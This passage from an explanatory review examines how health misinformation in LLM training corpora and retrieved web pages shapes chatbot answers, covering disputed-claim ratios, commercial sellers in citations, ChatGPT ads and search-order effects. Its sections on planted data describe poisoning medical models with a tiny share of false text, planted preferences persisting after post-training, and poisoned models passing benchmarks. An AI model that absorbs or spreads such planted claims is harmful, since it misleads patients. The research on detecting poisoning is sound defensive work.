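The last column stays fairly close to the first, as the simplified case predicts. For an individual fact, a model would favour the correct answer for a long stretch of training and then switch quickly, so the averages partly reflect how many facts had switched by the end. Concrete, familiar facts shifted more than specialised ones, even though both appeared in training on the same schedule.

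These models had already learned the correct facts, and the new passages were the only text in the extra training. A false health claim on the web is surrounded by billions of unrelated documents, and its correction may appear months earlier or later in training. The experiment by Churina and colleagues is good evidence that the balance of passages matters, but the percentages in the table shouldn't be applied to health claims in an ordinary corpus.

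### Twelve disputed claims in three training corpora

Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) measured that balance most directly for health claims in *Diagnosing our datasets*. They searched three open pretraining corpora for 12 pairs of keywords, such as "vaccines" and "autism", that stand for disputed or debunked claims. The corpora were Dolma, with 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), RedPajama, with 1.2 trillion, and C4, with 0.15 trillion.

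Many documents contain both words of a pair without connecting them. The researchers therefore took up to 100 documents per pair in which the two words appeared within 200 characters of each other, and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label each one as supporting the claim, opposing it or unknown. From the labels they calculated the support ratio:

support ratio = supporting documents / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

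The ratio leaves out the unknown documents, which were a substantial fraction. The researchers looked through these and found that most were low-quality text, such as long lists of terms, and were often near-copies of one another.

They also estimated how many supporting documents each corpus contained, by scaling up from the sample:

supporting total = documents with both words × share with the words close together × share of those labelled as supporting

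For vaccines and autism in Dolma, this gave about 46,000 supporting documents at a support ratio of 31%, which implies about 102,000 opposing documents (46,000 × 0.69 / 0.31). For fluoride and cancer, about 5,000 documents support the claim at a ratio of 61%, so about 3,200 oppose it. The table gives the estimates for all 12 pairs, with opposing documents calculated the same way.

| Claim | Supporting, Dolma | Opposing, Dolma | Ratio, Dolma | Ratio, C4 | Ratio, RedPajama |
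|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy and arthritis | 330 | 170 | 66% | 95% | 54% |
| Fluoride and cancer | 5,000 | 3,200 | 61% | 75% | 56% |
| Gerson therapy (a diet-based regime) and cancer | 7,200 | 6,600 | 52% | 50% | 57% |
| Antiperspirant and breast cancer | 1,800 | 2,400 | 43% | 54% | 47% |
| Vaccines and autism | 46,000 | 102,000 | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Ivermectin and COVID-19 | 27,000 | 63,000 | 30% | – | 35% |
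| Masks and oxygen levels | 390 | 950 | 29% | 0% | 33% |
| Chelation (drugs that bind metals) and autism | 990 | 3,300 | 23% | 44% | 24% |
| Chelation and cancer | 780 | 3,100 | 20% | 19% | 0% |
| 5G and COVID-19 | 7,000 | 47,000 | 13% | – | 4% |
| MMS (a bleach product) and autism | 120 | 1,900 | 6% | 58% | 5% |
| Vaccines and microchips | 330 | 7,900 | 4% | 4% | 10% |

In Dolma, opposing documents outnumber supporting ones for nine of the 12 claims. The three exceptions are less notorious than most of the others. Journalists and fact-checkers have written at length about microchips in vaccines, and most of the documents that mention the idea reject it. Magnets for arthritis have probably received much less attention, except from people who recommend them. If so, a corpus can contain more documents supporting a false claim than opposing it simply because few people thought the claim worth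 correcting.

C4 has a higher support ratio than Dolma for six of the claims, including those about fluoride and about vaccines and autism. Its pages date from 2019, before the pandemic, so it has no documents about COVID-19 and no corrections written since then. Its document counts are also small. Jia and colleagues estimate that C4 contains eight documents supporting the claim about MMS and autism, and one supporting the claim about microchips in vaccines.

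Even the figures for Dolma are approximate. With 100 documents that take a side, a ratio of 61% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and removing the unknown documents widens it. Fluoride's ratio in Dolma could therefore be close to an even split. The ratio for vaccines and autism is far enough below 50% that sampling error alone is unlikely to explain it, though any systematic mistakes in GPT-4o's labels would be a further source of error.

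Training text also includes documents that oppose true claims. When the researchers checked the statement that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine is safe and effective at preventing measles, 17% of the Dolma documents that took a side opposed it, largely because they described personal experiences.

Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the supporting documents into nine types of source, based on each document's web address and first 5,000 characters. Most came from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and very few came from peer-reviewed research, medical encyclopedias or forums for clinicians. The mix was different for ordinary medical language in the same corpus, Dolma. When the researchers traced hospital abbreviations, research publications supplied the largest share of documents for a typical term, at 46% in one set of abbreviations and 33% in another, while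 commercial health sites supplied 9% and 6%. A corpus can therefore contain a lot of medical research and still draw mainly on commercial sites and blogs for a particular disputed treatment.

### What models trained on that text answered

Jia and colleagues then asked four models about the same 12 claims. Three were trained on the corpora in the table: OLMo Instruct on Dolma, Flan-T5 on C4, and Alpaca on RedPajama. The fourth was Llama 3.1 Instruct, whose pretraining corpus Meta has not published. For each claim, the researchers asked directly whether there was any evidence for it, and also asked a question that assumed it was true, such as "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?" One author sorted the answers by hand.

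| | Denied the claim | Neutral | Supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 85% | 4% | 10% |
| Presupposing question | 54% | 13% | 31% |

Across four models and 12 claims, the number of supportive answers rose from about 5 of 48 to about 15. All four models correctly answered the direct question about chelation and cancer. When the question assumed that chelation works, Flan-T5 answered that doctors use it for cancer, while Alpaca and Llama 3.1 hinted at a benefit before mentioning the lack of evidence. Alpaca and Flan-T5 also gave technical-sounding explanations of how vaccines contain microchips, although both had denied this when asked directly.

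The weights were the same for both questions, so the training text alone can't explain the difference, but next-word training makes it understandable. Documents that explain how chelation treats cancer mostly come from people who believe it does, and a question that asks how it does makes that kind of text a more likely continuation. Only 4% of the C4 documents that took a side on the microchip claim supported it, and Flan-T5 still produced an explanation. A low share of supporting documents therefore gives some protection against false answers to a neutral question, but much less when the question is leading.

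Extra medical training didn't remove the problem. Jia and colleagues also tested models further trained on medical text such as research articles and clinical guidelines. These models supported the claim in 17% of answers to direct questions and 27% of answers to questions that presupposed it.

The fluoride claim is the best evidence that false claims carry over from training text. Models should do worse on this claim than on vaccines and autism if their answers depend on the balance of supporting and opposing documents, but better if they depend on the number of supporting documents, since Dolma has about nine times as many for vaccines and autism. None of the three models with open corpora denied that fluoridated water increases cancer risk or that magnet therapy works for arthritis. These two claims had the highest support ratios in Dolma and C4, and two of the three highest in RedPajama.

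Across all 12 claims, the pattern is much weaker. The researchers gave each answer 0 points for a denial, 1 for a neutral reply and 2 for support, and added the points for both questions. A claim's score had a correlation of 0.28 with its support ratio and −0.20 with its number of supporting documents, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. With 12 claims, a correlation needs to be nearly 0.6 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so neither result is distinguishable from zero.

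Splitting the claims into halves gives a more favourable impression. OLMo averaged 0.33 points on the six claims with the lowest support ratios and 0.67 on the six with the highest. But the totals are only 2 and 4 points, and changing one answer from denial to support could account for the difference. If OLMo also failed to deny the fluoride and magnet claims in both forms of the question, those two claims account for all 4 points. Alpaca's gap was larger, with averages of 0.5 and 1.5. When the researchers split the claims by number of supporting documents instead, OLMo's scores were equal and Alpaca's were higher for the claims with fewer documents.

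The number of documents matters more for facts that nobody disputes. In the other half of their study, Jia and colleagues tested whether models could expand abbreviations from hospital notes, and accuracy rose with the number of documents that used the abbreviation in its medical sense (correlations of 0.56 to 0.72). Clinicians write "AVSS", for "afebrile, vital signs stable", in thousands of discharge notes, but only about 12 documents in Dolma explain it. Of the models tested, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet got it right. Models have usually been trained on plenty of text about a disputed claim, but the share of that text that supports the claim could vary.

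Twelve claims are too few to settle this, and the researchers picked them because they were already known to be disputed. The three models with public training text are also old and small, with 7 to 11 billion parameters. The claims also differ in ways other than their support ratios. For example, developers may have trained models specifically to reject a link between vaccines and autism, but not claims about magnets. The fluoride result is consistent with carry-over, but the researchers didn't test this by altering the training text.

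### Small amounts of planted misinformation

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced a small part of The Pile, a public corpus that developers often use, with medical misinformation and trained models on the result. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens was enough to make the models more likely to repeat medical errors.

According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the altered text was about 2,000 articles containing vaccine misinformation, or one million of 100 billion tokens, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. A model that had given 20 harmful answers in 100 would now give about 21 if that increase is relative, or about 25 if it is in percentage points. Carew, in a digest for physicians, puts the increase in inaccurate responses at about 5%, with a p-value of 0.038, so chance would produce a difference that large roughly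 one time in 26. Carew also notes that the researchers used only one training corpus. The effect is probably real but modest, and the headline figure of 0.001% makes it sound stranger than it is.

The percentage is small because it compares the false articles with the whole corpus, and almost none of the corpus is about vaccines. The 2,000 articles total a million tokens, or 500 each on average. If the 46,000 documents in Dolma that link vaccines to autism are about as long, they total 23 million of its 2.3 trillion tokens, which is also 0.001%. On that assumption, ordinary web crawling has already collected false vaccine claims in about the same proportion that Alber and colleagues planted. Dolma has more than twice as many documents that dispute the link, so the effect on a model may be different.

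The effect of a given amount of false text should depend on what else the corpus contains about the topic. Adding 2,000 false articles to Dolma's documents on vaccines and autism would raise the support ratio from 31% to 32%. Adding the same number about magnet therapy would raise that topic's ratio from 66% to 93%. Jia and colleagues similarly conclude that a disputed claim can reach a model's answers without being frequent if too few documents debunk it.

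Alber and colleagues found that the altered models scored as well as unaltered ones on the open benchmarks researchers routinely use to evaluate medical models, which made them hard to spot. NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where Eric Oermann led the work, calls this result unexpected. It could happen because a benchmark that covers all of medicine may devote only one question in a hundred to vaccines, so a model that got all of those wrong would lose one percentage point. Churina and colleagues likewise found that their models could switch to false answers on particular facts while their scores on several general tests barely changed. A model can therefore have a high average score on medical questions and still be seriously wrong about one treatment, as GPT-4 was about evening primrose oil.

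Alber and colleagues also tested a way to catch such errors after a model has written its answer. Their method compares the answer with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things like drugs and diseases. If a chatbot wrote that evening primrose oil treats eczema, a check like this would look for a "treats" link between the two and flag the claim if there was none. The method works with any model because it needs only the text of the answer. NYU Langone reports that it ran in close to real time and that consumer hardware is enough.

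In the researchers' test, the check caught 91.9% of harmful content and had an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of harmful content that a check catches (recall, R) with the share of its flags that are correct (precision, P), so the second can be worked out from the other two figures:

P = (F1 × R) / (2R − F1) = (0.857 × 0.919) / (1.838 − 0.857) ≈ 0.80

About one flag in five was therefore a false alarm. The share would be higher in everyday use if harmful answers were rarer than in the test. If half of the test material was harmful, the check wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless half. At that rate, in a service where 5% of answers were harmful, it would correctly flag about 5 of every 100 answers and wrongly flag about 21. An operator could use the flags to trigger a second check, but blocking every flagged answer would remove a lot of good advice. Some false alarms may be hard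 to avoid because a knowledge graph can lack relationships that are new or that its makers missed.

### Larger models and later training

Larger models are not clearly more resistant to false training text. Churina and colleagues tested models from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, and the largest gave the highest share of false answers, about 64%. Li and colleagues found that larger models more clearly preferred formal, well-spelled text. That preference would help or hurt depending on whether the carefully written text agrees with the evidence.

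Larger models also learn more from rare text. Meta trained four versions of its original LLaMA on the same corpus. Jia and colleagues found that the version with 7 billion parameters explained 54% of hospital abbreviations correctly, while the one with 65 billion explained 71%. Much of the improvement came on terms that appear in relatively few documents. A larger model could likewise learn a correction that a smaller one missed, or a false claim that appears on only a few hundred pages. The experiments on false text are too small to show which effect is stronger in the much larger models behind current chatbots.

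Post-training can leave planted beliefs in place. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) describes models pretrained on text containing planted material that favoured one option over another in comparisons of facts and of products. After post-training, the models still consistently favoured the planted option, even when questions were phrased in new ways and the user's message contained no trigger. The researchers point out that companies have a financial interest in getting chatbots to recommend their products.

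That post-training, however, was meant to make the models helpful and harmless in general. Training against a particular myth may work better, as Garg and Fetzer suspected it had for COVID-19. But it would leave gaps, because developers have to know about a myth before they can train against it. For example, they surely know the claim that vaccines cause autism, but they may never have considered what their models say about magnets as a treatment for arthritis.

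## Commercial health sites in search results and chatbot citations

Companies that sell a treatment have an incentive to publish pages about it. Jia and colleagues searched training corpora and found that much of the text supporting disputed treatments came from commercial health sites, whose publishers sell something related to the page's topic. These companies also compete for places in search results, and a chatbot that searches the web can find and cite their pages.

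### Commercial sites on the results page

For *The Accessibility, Usability, and Reliability of Chinese Web-Based Information on HIV/AIDS* (2016), Niu, Luo and colleagues entered nine search terms into the Chinese search engines Baidu and Sogou in July 2015 and took the first 50 results for each. After they removed duplicates, forums and news groups, 85 websites remained, of which 63 (74%) were commercial. They classified sites by web address and stated affiliation, so "commercial" covers any company, including some that sell no treatment.

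The researchers picked the 15 sites that scored highest on a general website checklist and rated them with DISCERN, the 80-point tool for assessing treatment information. The ten commercial sites averaged 37.1 and the five non-commercial ones 55.2. More than half of the gap came from questions about reliability, such as whether a site cites its sources and mentions uncertainty. The commercial sites also scored lower on treatment information, but that difference could be due to chance because there were only five non-commercial sites and their scores varied widely.

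But the commercial sites were much easier to find. The table counts how often the 15 sites appeared in the first 20 results across the nine searches.

| Search engine | Ten commercial sites | Five non-commercial sites |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 27 | 1 |
| Sogou | 47 | 9 |

The website of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention never appeared in the first 20 results on either engine. Qiuyi, a commercial site that ranked 12th of the 15 sites on DISCERN, appeared 16 times on Sogou.

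Part of this lead comes from the search companies' own encyclopedias rather than from medical sellers. Baidu's encyclopedia, Baidu Baike, accounted for 13 of the 27 commercial appearances on Baidu but appeared only once on Sogou. Sogou's encyclopedia appeared six times on Sogou and never on Baidu. The search companies may have favoured their own products. Without the two encyclopedias, commercial sites still lead by 14 to 1 on Baidu and 40 to 9 on Sogou.

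English-language searches give a less one-sided result. For *Quality of Online Information on Multiple Myeloma Available for Laypersons* (2022), Staemmler, Sauer and colleagues searched Google, Bing and Yahoo in early 2020 for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The first 100 results from each engine led to 63 distinct websites. Foundations and patient groups ran 31, for-profit organisations 20 and news media 11.

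| | For-profit sites | Foundations and patient groups |
|---|---|---|
| Median JAMA score (out of 4) | 1 | 3 |
| Median key facts covered (out of 73) | 19 | 26 |
| Sites with a misleading or wrong fact | Over 20% | 6.5% |

The for-profit sites did clearly worse on the JAMA benchmarks for transparency and significantly worse on DISCERN, but the gap in key facts was not statistically significant. The difference in the last row is also uncertain, because only ten of the 63 sites contained a misleading or wrong fact. News sites had an error rate similar to that of for-profit sites. About half of the errors concerned how doctors manage the disease.

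Staemmler and colleagues found no correlation on any of the three engines between a site's rank and its DISCERN score, the number of key facts it covered or how recently it was updated. Srinivasan and colleagues, who searched for type 2 diabetes in December 2025, found that pages with lower DISCERN scores tended to rank higher on Bing, with no significant trend on Google or Yahoo. They tested nine trends, three measures on each of three engines. If the tests were independent and there were no real trends, at least one would reach significance about 37% of the time (1 − 0.95⁹), so the Bing result is weak evidence. The study also didn't separate commercial sites from the rest.

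Many health sites omit the same things regardless of who owns them. Most of the myeloma sites discussed treatment options, but few covered the risks. Of the 15 HIV sites, 11 scored poorly on treatment risks and 12 on what happens without treatment. Sellers of unproven treatments have more to gain from such omissions. Earlier research, which Jeremy Snyder and colleagues summarise in a study of chatbot citations, found that stem cell clinics exaggerate how well their treatments work, play down safety concerns and borrow the language of science. A page can do some of this without stating anything false, for instance by describing a real laboratory result and leaving out that no trial in patients has confirmed it. Someone who checked each claim would find no errors, and a chatbot that summarised the page accurately would leave out the same caveat.

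### Search engine optimisation on thinly covered topics

To optimise a page, a clinic's marketing staff find out what people type into search engines, put those words in the title and headings, answer the question near the top, and persuade other sites to link to the page. This works on any topic, but it should work better where few independent pages compete.

Suppose two topics have 20 commercial pages each, but the first also has 380 independent pages and the second only 20. If a search engine filled ten places without regard to ownership, commercial pages would on average take half a place on the first topic (10 × 20/400) and five places on the second (10 × 20/40). If optimisation made each commercial page three times as likely to be chosen as an independent one, they would take just over one place on the first topic and about seven on the second. This invented example shows that commercial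 pages can take a large share of the results for a treatment with few independent pages even without optimisation, and that the same optimisation gains them more places there.

Unproven treatments often get little coverage. Health agencies have little reason to write about treatments they don't offer, and research institutes seldom spend money promoting their pages. Much of the research is also behind paywalls. BMJ Group reports in its release on Tiller's chatbot audit that the scientific content chatbots draw on is typically limited to open-access or publicly available articles, which make up 30–50% of published studies. Sellers' pages are free to read because they exist to attract customers.

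### Stem cell clinics in chatbot answers

Companies in several countries already sell stem cell treatments for autism, Alzheimer's disease and cerebral palsy, although research continues and doctors can't yet confirm a benefit. Snyder and colleagues put 540 queries about these treatments to six chatbots from London, Montreal, New York, Paris and Toronto. Typical questions were "Are stem cells good for autism?" and "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?"

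The answers contained 5,025 links, about nine each. Simon Fraser University, where Snyder works, gives this breakdown of the main types of source:

| Type of source | Share of links |
|---|---|
| Research institutions | 49.1% |
| For-profit businesses selling treatments | 23.4% |
| News media | 11.9% |
| Community organisations | 9.7% |
| Government and other public institutions | 3.7% |

Nearly half of the links went to research institutions, so the sources were better than the headline figure suggests. But the chatbots linked to businesses selling treatments about six times as often as to public institutions, which are the most likely to tell parents plainly whether a treatment works.

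Some of the businesses didn't sell stem cells. Of the for-profit links, 17.3% (about 200 links, or 4% of the total) led to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis (ABA), a therapy for autistic people. None of the questions mentioned ABA. The researchers believe the clinics had written pages about stem cells purely to appear in related searches. If so, their search engine optimisation also worked on chatbots, whether or not the clinics intended it to.

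The clinics' motives are inferred, and a clinic might also write about stem cells because parents keep asking about them. Its page could be correct, since a business that sells behavioural therapy has a reason to advise against a rival treatment. Whatever the clinics' motives or the accuracy of their pages, the chatbots sent people who asked about stem cells to companies that sell something else.

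Optimising for a chatbot may differ from optimising for a results page because many chatbots retrieve passages rather than whole pages. A seller would therefore want each passage to make sense alone and to contain both the question and a favourable answer. The most direct test would be to publish several versions of a page that make the same claims in different words and count how often chatbots cite each one. The ABA links are weaker evidence because nobody varied the pages, so they show that such pages reach chatbots but not which features helped.

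### Why chatbots differ in how often they cite sellers

The share of links that led to for-profit providers varied enormously between chatbots.

| Chatbot | Links to for-profit providers |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

All six chatbots answered the same kinds of questions and had the same public web to draw on. A shortage of independent pages can explain why sellers appear at all, but not why one chatbot cited them more than 60 times as often as another. Most of that difference probably comes from developers' choices about which search index a chatbot uses, how it rewrites the user's question, whether it gives priority to certain kinds of website, and how many pages it cites.

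The number of links a chatbot gives may affect how often it cites sellers. The plain average of the six percentages is 19.6%, but sellers made up 23.4% of all links. The second figure is higher because the chatbots that cited sellers more often also tended to give more links. On a topic with few independent pages, a chatbot that lists five sources might cite only research papers and a health agency, while one that lists fifteen might run out of these and add clinics. Shorter lists could therefore reduce the number of sellers cited, but they would also give readers fewer sources to compare.

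The figures for Claude and Grok show that a chatbot can answer these questions while rarely linking to a seller. They don't show whether the answers were also more accurate. In Tiller's audit, which included questions on stem cells, an earlier version of Grok did no better overall than the other four chatbots. Non-commercial sources such as research papers can also mislead, for example when a chatbot supports the commercial claim that stem cells help autistic children by citing a promising experiment on mice.

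### AI Overviews and featured snippets

Pregnancy and baby care are much better covered by hospitals and health agencies, though many companies sell products to new parents. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026) ran 1,508 questions on these subjects through Google from a New York internet address in April 2025. They started with real Bing queries and rewrote some in positive, neutral and negative versions.

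The study compared two kinds of answer that Google displays above its ordinary links. A featured snippet is a passage copied from a web page, usually just one, while an AI Overview combines material from several. Overviews appeared for 84% of the questions and snippets for about a third.

| | AI Overviews | Featured snippets | Ordinary links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total links | 3,779 | 490 | 14,634 |
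| Different websites | 498 | 121 | 1,415 |
| Low-credibility share, most-linked sites only | 17% | 9% | 35% |

Hu and colleagues first sorted the websites with a commercial classification service. Health sites were the largest group in overviews, snippets and ordinary links, and their share was larger in the first two. Business and shopping sites were significantly more common in snippets than among ordinary links. A commercial source also matters more in a snippet, because its text becomes the whole answer. Overviews had about three links on average, so a seller's page would usually be one source among several.

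The last row of the table seems to contradict this, since snippets have the smallest share of low-credibility sources. That row comes from a second analysis, in which the researchers judged the 144 most frequently linked websites by hand. They counted both online shops and social media as low-credibility, so the high figure for ordinary links may be due as much to social media as to shops. The second analysis would also miss small sellers that appear only once or twice, which the first would include.

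The researchers also warn that low- and medium-credibility sites together supplied nearly half of the sources for overviews and snippets. The medium group includes Wikipedia and non-profit organisations as well as commercial health media, so this share is less worrying than it seems. The high-credibility group includes hospitals and clinics and doesn't exclude private ones, so a clinic that Snyder's team would count as a for-profit seller could count here as a highly credible source. The percentages from the two studies therefore aren't comparable.

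Google showed both an overview and a snippet for 322 of the questions, and the two were inconsistent in 32% of these cases. Most of the conflicts were about numbers, such as how long baby acne lasts, or about conditions and risks that only one answer mentioned. Direct contradictions made up less than 2% of all pairs but 11% of pairs on yes-or-no questions. One was about feta cheese, which can carry listeria, a bacterium that can cause miscarriage. Hu and colleagues did not check which answer was medically correct, or whether conflicts were more common when a snippet came from a seller. Advice to see a health professional appeared in only 11% of overviews and 7% of snippets, though not every question about babies calls for it.

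Snippets appeared for 48% of negatively worded questions, such as whether juice is unsafe for infants, and for 25% of neutral ones. Parents who are already worried are therefore more likely to see an answer that relies on a single page. The researchers found no significant link between a question's wording and the overview's tone.

The audit also found 157 overviews that were in the code of the results page but hidden from users. Many contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. Google evidently screens some answers after its model has written them, but the audit contains no evidence that Google screens for commercial sources.

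### Citing a seller and repeating its claims

Both audits count links, and a link to a seller doesn't mean the chatbot repeated the seller's claims. A chatbot might cite a clinic's price list in a paragraph that warns against unproven treatments. It might take the definition of a stem cell from the clinic's website but base its assessment of the treatment on a research review. It can also repeat a seller's claim while citing a news article about the clinic, and a count of commercial links would not include that citation.

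A chatbot may give no link for claims it learned in training. GPT-4 answered a question about evening primrose oil without searching, and its answer could have come from a supplement seller's page, a patient charity or an old journal article.

The evidence on repeated claims is therefore indirect. Snyder describes the chatbots as presenting information "as a sort of ground truth with a little link" to a source that looks reputable. This is a researcher's impression, not a count of answers that endorsed a treatment. Tiller's team did judge the answers, and epocrates' *Confident answers, shaky facts* (2026), a digest for clinicians, lists stem cell therapies among the high-risk areas in that audit. But the audit's questions were meant to draw out misinformation, and its ratings don't identify where a bad answer came from. Amirshahi and colleagues showed that a misleading page can change a model's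 answer when researchers give it to the model. Whether sellers' pages have the same effect in ordinary use depends on how the chatbot weighs them against the research papers it also retrieves.

A study could test this by listing each claim about benefits and risks in a chatbot's answer and looking for the same claim in the pages it cited. For claims that matched a seller's page, the researchers would remove that page from the retrieved documents and ask the question again several times, since chatbots' answers vary. If the claim usually disappeared, the page was probably responsible. If it stayed, the model had learned it in training or found it elsewhere. The researchers would also have to check for missing risks, because an answer based on a seller's page may mislead mainly by what it leaves out.

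### Health advertising in ChatGPT

Sellers can also pay to appear beside a chatbot's answers. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. At first, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, ads could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In April, the company stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical advice.

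OpenAI's current ad rules distinguish between general and personal health questions. *Ad policies* (2026), updated on November 20, bars ads from conversations about a sensitive health condition that affects the user, a relative or a close friend. Approved US advertisers in certain categories, including hospitals, medical testing, dental services and dietary supplements, may run ads case by case. OpenAI does not accept ads that promote experimental therapies or make unsupported treatment claims, and it generally prohibits medical advertising outside the US.

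Under these rules, a stem cell clinic can't advertise an experimental treatment for autism in ChatGPT. Google's *Pharmaceutical products and services policy* also bars ads for stem cell therapy. In Snyder's study, 24% of ChatGPT's links and 28% of Gemini's went to for-profit providers. A business that both companies would reject as an advertiser can still appear as a source, without paying or being labeled as a seller.

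Supplements are a harder case because an approved company could probably advertise evening primrose oil if the ad made no medical claims. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system chooses ads partly by their relevance to the conversation and places them below the answer. Someone who asked whether the oil helps eczema could therefore read that it doesn't and see an ad for it directly underneath. The ad's position would suggest the connection even if the ad didn't mention eczema. Someone who asked about their own child's eczema might see no ad if OpenAI's software treated the condition as sensitive.

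Ads on commercial health questions are already common in ChatGPT. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reports an analysis by SE Ranking, which sells ad-tracking software. In July 2026, ChatGPT showed ads on 28.69% of SE Ranking's commercial healthcare prompts, slightly above the average of 25.94% across 20 subjects. Google's AI Mode showed ads on 2.64% of healthcare queries, but SE Ranking measured this three weeks earlier with a different set of queries, so the tenfold gap is unreliable. Because SE Ranking chose commercial prompts, the 28.69% figure doesn't show how often ads appear when someone asks whether a treatment works, or that OpenAI broke its rule on personal health conversations.

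Hospitals are among the new advertisers. *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026) describes a service that plans ChatGPT campaigns for US hospital groups and has begun with a cardiology programme at an academic medical centre. WebMD Ignite also uses data on how visible its clients are in chatbot answers to decide where to advertise. Hospitals are more reputable advertisers than stem cell clinics, but they too have an interest in which treatments people ask for.

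OpenAI says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot influence its answers. Outsiders could test this because users on the free plan can turn ads off in exchange for lower usage limits. A researcher could ask the same health questions many times with ads on and off and compare how often the answers recommend treatments that advertisers sell.

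## The order and mix of retrieved pages

A misleading search result affects only the people who look at it, and most people look at just a few results. Its effect also depends on the information in the other results. Researchers have varied the order and mix of search results to see how people's decisions change, and some have since run similar experiments on language models.

### What people read on a results page

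Eye-tracking studies have found that searchers usually view the first two results and pay about half as much attention to the third as to the first, according to Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017), in *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People’s Decisions*. This is possibly because people take a high rank as a sign that a page is trustworthy. Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2023), in *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results*, tested this in three online experiments with 3,196 people in the United States. They put search results about COVID-19 in random order, asked each participant to click the one they would choose, and then asked how trustworthy some of them were.

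Participants in the experiments clicked higher-ranked results more often but didn't rate them as more trustworthy. They rated misinformation as much less trustworthy than accurate results, even when it was near the top, and its presence didn't lower their trust in the accurate results below it. All the accurate results came from established medical websites, which may have made the misinformation easier to spot. Still, the experiments suggest that rank matters mainly because it affects what people read.

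The first search may also matter more than later ones. In *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (Wang and Liu, 2024), 1,321 people made three searches in a row on debated topics such as zoos and school uniforms. Most of the change in their opinions came after the first search. On Google, an AI Overview may appear above the first result. In an experiment described in *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), people answered health questions less accurately when the overview was wrong.

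### Treatment decisions after one-sided search results

Pogacar and colleagues asked 60 university students whether each of ten treatments works. According to Cochrane reviews, five work and five don't. Students could answer "helps", "does not help" or "inconclusive", and "inconclusive" always counted as incorrect. For two of the treatments, each student answered without any search results. For the other eight, they saw a page of ten search results. They could open the results but couldn't run another search.

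The researchers varied whether eight or only two of the ten results were correct, and whether the first correct result was in first or third place. They chose these lopsided mixes partly because earlier research had found that a real search engine's results on treatments were similarly skewed towards "yes". They called a decision harmful if it was the opposite of the truth, such as saying that an ineffective treatment helps.

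| Results shown | Place of first correct result | Correct decisions | Harmful decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43% | 20% |
| 8 correct, 2 wrong | 1st | 70% | 6% |
| 8 correct, 2 wrong | 3rd | 59% | 13% |
| 2 correct, 8 wrong | 1st | 23% | 35% |
| 2 correct, 8 wrong | 3rd | 23% | 41% |

Students decided correctly 65% of the time when most of the results were correct and 23% of the time when most were wrong. Picking one of the three answers at random would be right a third of the time, so the students who saw mostly wrong results did worse than chance, even though the top three results always included at least one correct page.

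Position had a smaller effect, if it had any. Moving the highest-ranked correct result from first to third place lowered accuracy by 11 points when most results were correct, but did not lower it when most were wrong. The overall effect on correct decisions was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), and the effect on harmful decisions fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Each row of the table covers 120 decisions, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

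One of the treatments was probiotics for eczema, which the Cochrane review found unhelpful. A third of the students who saw no search results got this right, compared with 17% of those who saw mostly wrong results and 75% of those who saw mostly correct ones. Half of the 12 students who saw no results correctly said that cinnamon doesn't help treat diabetes, but none of the 24 who saw mostly wrong results did. Students who said they knew a treatment well were harder to mislead. When they saw mostly wrong results, they decided correctly 34% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, but they still did no better than students who saw no results.

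The order in which students read the pages may have mattered more than the order on the screen. Abualsaud and Smucker (2019), in *Exposure and Order Effects of Misinformation on Health Search Decisions*, analyzed the click records from this experiment. Students had opened about four pages per question. Among those who opened exactly two, 56% decided correctly when they opened the wrong page first and the correct one second, compared with 28% when the order was reversed.

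The same pattern appears in the full set of clicks. When most results were wrong, accuracy was 29% if the first page opened was correct and 21% if it was wrong. For the last page opened, the figures were 41% and 18%. This could mean that people remember best what they read last, or that they stop reading when they find a page that agrees with what they already think. Abualsaud and Smucker couldn't check the second explanation because nobody had asked the students for their opinions beforehand.

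In 22 cases, a student saw mostly incorrect search results and answered without opening a page, and 55% of these decisions were harmful. The titles and snippets may have misled the students, or they may have already been sure of a wrong answer before they saw the results.

### Vaccination searches on an altered Google

Pogacar and colleagues chose the questions and the pages. In an earlier study, *The Impact of Search Engine Selection and Sorting Criteria on Vaccination Beliefs* (Allam, Schulz and Nakamoto, 2014), people typed their own searches into altered versions of Google without knowing about the changes. The study began with 39 American marketing students in Switzerland, who spent ten minutes looking up vaccination. Some used ordinary Google. Others used a version that searched only health agencies and sites certified under a quality code, or one that searched only antivaccination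 sites.

Knowledge of vaccination improved significantly only among students whose results came from health agencies and certified sites. Those who saw only antivaccination sites became more worried about side effects in adults and more inclined to believe that vaccination does more harm than good. But the evidence that opinions changed is weak. The researchers asked three groups 15 opinion questions each and found four significant changes among the 45 comparisons, where about two would be expected by chance.

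The second, larger experiment had 197 participants from an online work platform. One group used ordinary Google. For the other five, antivaccination pages made up 0%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of each page of results. As that share rose, knowledge scores fell (p = 0.03), fear of side effects grew (p = 0.006), and people acknowledged fewer benefits of vaccination (p = 0.03).

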